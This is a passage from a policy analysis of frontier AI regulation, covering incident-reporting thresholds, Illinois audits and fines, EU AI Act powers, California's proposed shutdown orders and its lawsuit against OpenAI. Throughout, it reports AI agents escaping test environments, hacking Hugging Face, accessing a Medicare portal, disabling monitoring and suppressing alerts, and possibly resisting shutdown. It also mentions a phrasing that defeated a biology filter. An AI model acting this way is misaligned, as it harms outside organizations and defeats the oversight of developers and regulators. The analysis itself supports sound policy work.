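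This event is further from the state definitions. Access to a health portal can seriously breach privacy without killing or injuring anyone, and one such breach falls far short of a catastrophe as the states define it. Even if a model had posed as a patient to log in, it would have deceived the Australian government, not its developer. The deception category would apply only if the model had also hidden its actions from OpenAI to defeat the company's controls. Even then, the state would have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, which would be difficult if the model had accessed only one portal. The exclusion for evaluations would matter only if OpenAI had set up a test to provoke that kind of deception. Unless such facts emerge, the access was probably not reportable.

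OpenAI reported the access 10 to 40 days after learning of it, depending on when in August that was. If California's 15-day deadline had applied, OpenAI would have met it only if it learned of the access on or after August 26. A 72-hour deadline would have expired by September 3 at the latest, a week before the report. No deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened the longer delay, the month or more that passed before OpenAI discovered the access.

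### How the EU definition differs

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights. It sets no minimum number of victims and no billion-dollar threshold. The Code also sets reporting deadlines for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks.

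OpenAI has signed the Code, and the attack on Hugging Face looks like the kind of cyberattack the Code describes. A report would have been due on July 25, counting from July 20. The intrusion might also meet the Act's definition of a serious incident if the agents obtained the personal data of people in the EU.

The main obstacle to requiring a report under the Act is that its duties generally begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, and OpenAI had not released the research model behind most of the attack. The other agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and the argument for a report is stronger if OpenAI was already offering that model in the EU. The EU definition fits the attack better than the state definitions do, but the state laws more clearly cover a model that only its developer uses.

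The Code's cybersecurity category is again the best fit for the Medicare access, if the breach was serious. The fundamental rights category is harder to apply, because it concerns duties under EU law and the affected people were presumably in Australia.

### Why near misses matter

CalMatters describes California's threshold for reporting as high, and notes that advocates of tighter regulation want to lower it so that it covers more events like the hackings. The argument for doing so is partly statistical. Suppose one in 200 escapes by a model injures somebody. The chance that 80 escapes in a row injure nobody is

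0.995^80 ≈ 67%.

A state that receives reports only of injuries would then have a two in three chance of learning about none of 80 failures. The figure of 80 is based on California's complaint against OpenAI, which alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly.

The legislature wrote in the findings of SB 53, as published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, that incident reporting makes it possible to monitor AI's effects after deployment. Reports of deaths alone would be a poor way to monitor those effects.

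Other industries learned the value of early reports after disasters. In 1937, more than 100 Americans died from Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine its maker had not tested for safety. Congress responded the next year by requiring evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962 it also required drug companies to report harmful reactions. Such reports can reveal reactions too rare to appear in a trial. One partnership between academic researchers and regulators investigated individual cases and found dangerous reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that both trials and routine surveillance had missed.

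Transport regulators also collected information on near misses. American aviation has a separate database for near collisions in midair. A law passed in 2000 required vehicle manufacturers to send the road safety regulator early warning data on possible defects. Gailmard and colleagues credit such reporting in aviation with helping to reduce both deaths and near misses, though aircraft safety and training also improved over the same decades.

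The greatest benefit of reporting AI incidents may be warning other developers. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. Meta has also said that its AI got into systems it shouldn't have. If one company had noticed such a failure in April and a regulator had passed on the technical details, others could have checked their own test environments before July. The US cybersecurity agency CISA already does something similar for ordinary software. Its pilot program told more than 7,600 organizations about weaknesses in their systems, which led them to fix or contain more than three million of these weaknesses.

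Gailmard and colleagues nevertheless recommend that compulsory reporting start with a narrow list of a few clear categories. Their examples of severe events that belong on the list include security breaches and emergent malicious behavior, neither of which has to injure anyone, so the attack on Hugging Face would clearly be reportable. The states' list is narrow for a different reason, which is that most incidents on it become reportable only once they cause harm.

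### What a wider duty would cost

Requiring developers to report anything unusual would be the simplest way to capture more incidents, but the important reports would get lost among the rest. In the earlier example, a company with two misuse filters still had about 1,100 alerts a day for staff to investigate. Ten such companies would send the state about four million alerts a year.

A duty limited to serious losses of control would be much more manageable. If each of ten developers had 80 a year and an official spent two days on each, the work would take

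10 × 80 × 2 = 1,600 days,

or about seven full-time staff. They would need to understand frontier models, and those people are scarce. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count the triage of incident information among the choices that California has to make early.

Incident counts in public databases depend strongly on what the collectors include. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). A separate monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, counted 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. Both cover far more than frontier models, and neither is a count of developers' reports to governments. The rise in the AI Incident Database doesn't prove that AI became more dangerous, because people used AI more and journalists paid it more attention. Without figures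 on use, a regulator could likewise mistake a rise in developers' reports for a rise in danger.

Legal exposure is a more difficult problem. The figure of more than 80 losses of control came from what OpenAI told the Attorney General's office, and it now appears in the state's lawsuit, which other developers' lawyers will have noticed. In Illinois, incident reports go directly to the Attorney General, so a company has reason to interpret the definition of a reportable incident narrowly, or to avoid investigations that might uncover one. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but that doesn't stop the state from using them in court.

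Aviation rules that encourage pilots to report their own mistakes offer a partial model for AI. American pilots can send these reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration can punish pilots, but it normally won't suspend a pilot's license over a mistake that the pilot reported promptly. The protection excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. A similar rule for AI could waive the civil penalty for a near miss that a developer reports on time, but leave the developer liable for reckless conduct and any harm to others. Without such limits, a developer could report a failure simply to escape punishment.

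Voluntary reporting systems miss many events even when they shield people from liability, and compulsory systems miss events that the developer fails to recognize. Gailmard and colleagues therefore favor combining the two. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, while customers, users and researchers could report anything else that worried them. A hospital's voluntary report might reveal an incident that the developer had missed or kept quiet about. The states already accept reports from the public, but only about critical safety incidents, and an outsider will rarely know whether a model deceived its developer.

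There are no official figures yet on how well the existing duty works. The web page for California's portal gives no count of reports, and the state's first yearly summary isn't due before January 2027. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that no critical safety incidents occurred, that developers missed them, or that lawyers decided they didn't qualify.

### California's 48-hour proposal

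In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The recommendations he released in November call for wider reporting. They would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, CalMatters reports. The legislature would have to pass a bill to put these proposals into effect.

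Shortening the deadline from 15 days to two would have required a report on the Hugging Face attack by July 22, if the attack qualified. But neither deadline applies to an event outside the definition, so the wider definition is the more important half of the proposal. A bill that changed only the deadline would do little about incidents like the Medicare access.

The state should ask developers for the basic facts within 48 hours and, like the EU Code, require updates and a final analysis. Forty-eight hours is enough time to write a short notice but not a reliable explanation. If the law required a full account that quickly, developers would send guesses or vague, lawyer-approved statements.

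A workable rule could require developers to notify the government whenever a frontier model enters an outside system without permission, defeats its containment measures, or has its weights stolen, whether or not anyone is harmed. The rule should also apply during evaluations if the model affects anything outside the test environment. Developers could report less serious failures, such as an escape attempt they blocked, in a confidential quarterly summary that also gives the number of agents they ran, so that officials could calculate failure rates. The Illinois General Assembly already requires regular summaries of risk assessments from internal use, and developers could include near misses in them without a new reporting channel.

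Lawmakers will probably get some of these categories wrong at first. California has amended its data breach law several times to cover new kinds of sensitive information, such as biometric data. An agency with the power to adjust the list of reportable AI incidents could do so faster than the legislature.

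## What regulators can do with the findings

Suppose the auditor reports the worse version of the seventh release, in which the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons and the large laboratory sold it a day before anyone began to review the safeguards. The Illinois Attorney General could sue the laboratory for a fine. The European Commission could run its own tests on the model and, in an extreme case, make the laboratory take it off the market. California officials have proposed a power to shut down a dangerous model at once, but they don't have it yet.

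### Which failures Illinois can punish

The Illinois General Assembly listed five failures for which a large frontier developer may have to pay a civil penalty:

1. failing to publish or send a document that the act requires, or producing one that doesn't meet the requirements;
2. making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with its safety framework;
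3. failing to have the yearly independent audit;
4. failing to report a critical safety incident;
5. failing to comply with its own safety framework.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the amount depends on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so a victim can't bring a case under the act. After a hearing, the emergency management agency can also fine a developer $1,000 for each day that its yearly disclosure statement is missing or contains false information.

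An adverse audit finding is not on the list. It is evidence of a violation, but the Attorney General would still have to persuade a court that the company broke its framework. That should be easy for the seventh release, because the framework required a signed review before each release and the deployment log shows when the model went live.

The auditor's findings don't always match the legal violations. The penalty clause covers any failure to comply with the framework, material or not, so the harmless version of the late signature could count as a violation even though the auditor dismissed it. Any fine should be small. The auditor may also criticize the company because its software allows unsigned releases, but that weakness alone probably breaks no rule on the list unless the company promised in its framework to block them.

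The list also doesn't mention obstructing an auditor. If a developer withheld the release minutes, the Attorney General would have to argue that an audit without them didn't satisfy the act. The list also omits retaliation against whistleblowers, which the legislature prohibited separately by amending the state's Whistleblower Act.

The Attorney General may need more than the redacted report to win a lawsuit. A developer must keep an unredacted copy while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, so the state could ask a court to order the company to produce it. But the act creates no special power to demand records before a lawsuit, so officials would have to use their general powers under other laws or sue first.

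### Small fines for large companies

A company with $8 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum fine for a first violation, in about 66 minutes. If releasing a model a day early won a $20 million contract, the fine would remove little of the incentive to do it. For a developer at the $500 million threshold, the maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The first fine for skipping an audit is also a weak deterrent. A moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more, about the same as the maximum penalty for a first failure to have one. A second failure could cost $3 million, so developers have little financial reason to keep refusing.

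Several violations could add up. If a court treated five unreviewed releases as one first violation and four later ones, the maximum would be

$1 million + 4 × $3 million = $13 million,

or 0.16% of the laboratory's revenue. The act doesn't specify whether a "subsequent" violation must come after a judgment on the first, so the company could argue for a lower limit.

Publicity may deter developers more than these fines do. Hospitals and banks that buy AI services could read in the published summary that a supplier broke its own safety rules, and some would ask for an explanation or switch suppliers. That pressure is weaker when every competitor has a similar finding, or when redactions hide how serious the violation was.

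### The European Commission's powers

The Commission has had enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It normally starts with a request for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the provider has to send and by when, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

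If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its interface or source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

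In the earlier example of a phrasing that defeated the biology filter, the Commission could first ask for the laboratory's monitoring records and updated risk assessment. If the laboratory sent only a summary, outside experts could attack the filter. If they easily got past it, the Commission could require a better filter and restrict the model in the EU until the laboratory had one.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher limit above €500 million in turnover, so it applies to nearly every developer that the US states would classify as large. For the $8 billion laboratory, 3% is $240 million, which is 240 times the Illinois maximum for a first violation. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act's duties, misleading the Commission, refusing access to a model or ignoring a required measure. The provider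 has a right to reply before it is fined, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

The EU has much stronger powers than Illinois, but the Commission has no yearly governance audit to help it identify problems. It has to find them itself or learn of them from incident reports, the scientific panel or the press. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models, so that it can rely less on what companies provide.

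### What Brussels has used so far

By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly confirmed only requests for information. It sent the first on August 29, less than a month after its powers began. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data.

On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about their agents' escapes from test environments, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes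 don't know what their agents are doing. A regulator that collects reports one at a time can therefore miss a pattern across them.

The companies' replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December, unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

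Such a case would test how far the AI Act applies inside a laboratory. The Act exempts some research before a model goes on the market, and the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission could argue that a company that let agents escape during testing had failed in that duty.

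A fine would also cause political problems, because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. That hasn't always deterred the Commission, which fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under a different law, the Digital Markets Act.

### California's proposed baseline standards

In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked two state agencies whether California needed stronger rules. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on November 16, mainly recommends that the state, instead of each company, set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed verification organizations would turn the standards into tests and check whether companies meet them throughout development and deployment.

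State standards would fill the largest gap in the Illinois audit, which a developer can pass by following a weak framework. An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have had a state commission write both minimum standards and more demanding ones based on emerging best practice, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

In Illinois, the Attorney General must show that a company broke the law. Under California's plan, a company would have to demonstrate that it complied, and a court could make this a condition of developing further models, according to Wiblin, who supports the plan and would go further. This would give companies a strong reason to keep good records, but it could be unfair where nobody yet knows how to demonstrate the required result. The state should therefore put this burden on companies only for standards that competent auditors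 can test.

Another recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. For a cap to be enforceable, legislators would need to define AI research so that companies couldn't avoid the cap by calling the same work product development.

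### Emergency shutdown orders

California would also gain the power to order an immediate halt to a model. As UA.News describes the proposal, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. The order would take effect before any court reviewed it, but the developer could challenge it and ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger has passed. Afterward, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its guidance.

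According to CalMatters, the power is for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system. Companies would have to show in advance that they can shut their models down, and an independent evaluator would check their shutdown plans. Testers would look for ways a shutdown might fail, for instance if the model resisted it or had copied its weights elsewhere.

A simple calculation shows why the least restrictive measure matters. Suppose that suspending a model for three days would cost its customers $60 million, and that the feared catastrophe would cost $10 billion. Suspension is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of the catastrophe by more than

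$60 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.6 percentage points.

If officials could remove the same threat by blocking only biology questions, at a cost of $1 million, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would be enough to justify the block. Weaker evidence can therefore justify a narrow measure. The legislature could apply the demanding trigger only to complete shutdowns and let officials order limited restrictions sooner.

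An order to stop an attack can't help if nobody knows which model is responsible. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents a week after it had ended, so California couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop it in time. An order in late July might still have limited further damage. An order to a developer also can't stop an open-weight model, because the developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers.

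None of this is law. Legislators could propose bills from December 7, 2026, and a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but would need a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority, but would take effect about three months after the session ended. Wiblin expects opponents to challenge any resulting law as a restriction on free speech, an attempt to regulate beyond California's borders or, in the case of shutdowns, a denial of due process.

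Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. Governor-elect Becerra has welcomed standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. He didn't mention the cap on self-improvement, which may be the hardest measure to enact.

### How an audit can affect liability

An audit can also matter in lawsuits by people whom a model harms. Illinois's AI act gives them no right to sue, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and the company's audit may help answer that.

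An audit report can reduce or increase a laboratory's liability, depending on how the laboratory responds. For example, an auditor might find in March that ten former employees can still open a laboratory's model weights. If the laboratory closes their accounts within a week, the report helps show that the laboratory took care. If it does nothing and a thief uses one of the accounts in June, the report helps the victim show that the laboratory knew of the danger.

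California's SB 813 works in roughly this way. Lawmakers dropped an early plan to give certified developers some protection from lawsuits, but a court may still consider an audit. The protection would have given companies a stronger reason to volunteer. It would also have left victims worse off whenever an auditor was mistaken or lenient, so the final law's weaker effect is easier to defend while auditing standards are so new.

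Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, reports the more optimistic view that audits lead companies to improve their safety and so reduce their legal exposure. This works only if managers act on the findings. A company that expects to ignore them would be safer in court without a written record, which is one reason a voluntary scheme may miss the companies that most need auditing.

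### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California is already using its existing powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. Both claims are based on general state law, so he doesn't need to prove that the attack was a critical safety incident under SB 53.

The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the state as calling OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. The state also alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other organizations'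 systems without permission.

The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. In 2017, a state appeals court accepted a nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta's case is harder in one respect, because much of the harm he alleges is still a risk, whereas lead had already poisoned many children.

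The state wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains. Two OpenAI entities are named defendants. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

The penalty could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement as a violation instead. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. Each violation carried a penalty of $1,250, but the total was high because there were so many brochures and other communications. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

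The requested court order may matter more than the money. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the order would make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. A judge could then enforce safety measures that no California statute currently requires, but only against OpenAI and probably after years of litigation.

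OpenAI told CBS News, for *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. Similar failures at other companies support a rule for the whole industry, but they don't excuse OpenAI. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

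### Could the FTC enforce the White House Accord?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices anywhere in the United States. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their published privacy promises, although no law had required them to make those promises.

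The six companies that signed the White House Accord took on some legal risk, even though the Accord is voluntary. If a signatory told business customers that an independent auditor had assessed its controls when none had, the FTC would have a plausible case. The case would be much weaker if an auditor had done a superficial one-week review, because the Accord doesn't define an adequate assessment. A company could also announce that it was leaving the Accord, after which customers would have little reason to feel misled.

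The FTC is at best a partial substitute for a law that makes companies' promises binding. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order against the practice and seek penalties if the company later breaks it. It would also have to choose to sue companies that had signed an agreement with the president who appoints its members.

### The federal proposals

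Two proposals from the same group of House members would give the federal government a direct role. On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every six months.

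The auditors would be licensed independent verification organizations, certified by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), they would have access to company records, staff and systems, which is broader than the "materials" that Illinois promises. CAISI would receive $300 million over three years. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost 30 times the Illinois maximum for a first offence.

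In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. States could still enforce civil rights, privacy and labor laws and regulate how people use AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists two California laws that would lose force wholly or partly, one on disclosing training data and one on marking AI-generated content. The sponsors would also "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Critics see little difference between that and abolishing them. The audit duty would expire after the same three years unless Congress renewed it.

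On July 23, Obernolte introduced a second, narrower measure, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which has five original cosponsors, including Trahan. It would set national rules, varying with a developer's size, on transparency, risk management, independent audits and incident reporting. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors present uniform standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

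| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | Who enforces it | Strongest measure | Maximum fine for one 30-day violation by the $8 billion laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from January 1, 2028 | Attorney General | Civil penalty | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
| EU AI Act | In force; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | European Commission | Recall of a model | $240 million |
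| California's November recommendations | Proposed; no bill passed | State officials and courts | Immediate shutdown | Not set |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | CAISI would oversee developers | Civil penalty | $30 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before the House | To be settled by Congress | To be settled by Congress | To be settled by Congress |

Neither federal proposal is law. If a bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

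### Preemption so far

When Congress overrides state law in this way, it is called preemption. Earlier attempts to preempt state AI laws have failed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a second attempt, through the annual defense bill, also failed. President Trump then tried to pressure states without Congress, through a December 2025 executive order that directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of the funding in a $42.5 billion broadband program from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to federal preemption.

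The June draft offered more in return than earlier attempts because it would have replaced state rules with federal ones. Labor unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission still rejected it within hours. A safety group argued that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Wiblin has heard that preemption is practically ruled out for the rest of this Congress, and he expects public anger about AI to make it difficult in the next.

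Even without preemption, Illinois would let developers follow an equivalent federal rule in place of its own. The June draft might not qualify because it gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, while Illinois gives them 72 hours, though the draft would require more frequent audits than Illinois does. If Illinois accepted a federal rule, a developer that chose to follow it and then broke it would also violate the Illinois act, so the state could still sue.

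### One national rule or several

The argument for a national rule is strongest for risks that threaten the whole country and require federal expertise. A biological attack could spread across every state, and federal agencies hold secret information about weapons that a state auditor may never see. A single regulator could also compare all the developers, keep one list of competent auditors and warn the other companies when one finds a new weakness. Under separate state laws, a developer may have to explain the same incident several times under different definitions.

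But these laws conflict less than this suggests. CSIS finds that frontier AI laws have converged on the same basic duties, including a safety framework. The remaining differences are often in how strict the laws are, so a developer that meets Illinois's shorter deadline also meets California's longer one. Some requirements do conflict. For example, California requires registered auditors to keep their supporting documents, while Illinois lets developers forbid it. Congress could resolve such conflicts without removing the states' other powers.

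States have acted while Congress has not, and because their rules differ, others can see which ones work. California has an additional claim to regulate because many leading laboratories are there and can't quickly move their researchers elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues, who advised the state in 2025, recommended coordinating with other jurisdictions while recognizing a state's basic duty to keep its citizens safe. But a mistake by California would affect users across the country who can't vote there, which is a fair reason for Congress to limit drastic measures such as shutdown orders.

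The best compromise would be a federal minimum that states could exceed, with preemption only where state and federal rules actually conflict or where Congress has provided an equally strong replacement. A replacement that expires after three years isn't equally strong unless the state laws return when it lapses. Developers would get less uniformity than they want, but people in Illinois wouldn't lose a yearly audit in exchange for federal protection that Congress might fail to renew.

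### Cost, secrecy and speed

Overlapping rules would be a manageable expense for developers, although companies object to it. If four governments each required a separate $1 million audit, the $8 billion laboratory would pay $4 million, or 0.05% of its revenue. A developer at the $500 million threshold would pay a more noticeable 0.8%. A better objection is that separate audits would waste the time of the few people who can do them. Governments could avoid most of that waste by accepting one audit that covered all their requirements.

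Disclosure creates a risk that grows with the number of regulators. Suppose five offices each store a developer's unredacted findings, and each has a 2% chance of a breach every year. The chance of at least one breach in a year is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10%.

This is a reason to keep the complete report in one secure place where officials from several governments could read it, but not a reason to withhold it from them.

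Trump emphasizes two objections, slower innovation and competition from China. According to KPBS, he remains committed to faster development and has called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy". The Illinois audit should hardly affect speed, because it covers the past year and doesn't delay any release. A mandatory check before each release would slow development more. With a major model released about every 110 days, a two-week check would take up 13% of the cycle if it couldn't run alongside other work.

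That delay means patients, businesses and researchers wait longer for the benefits of a better model. Safety and innovation sometimes conflict, although Nick Maduros, who heads the California agency behind the November report, calls them "two sides of the same coin". It would be better to limit compulsory delays to models that cross a dangerous threshold. A developer would then have to wait two weeks to release a model that might help someone build a weapon, but not to release a slightly better writing assistant.
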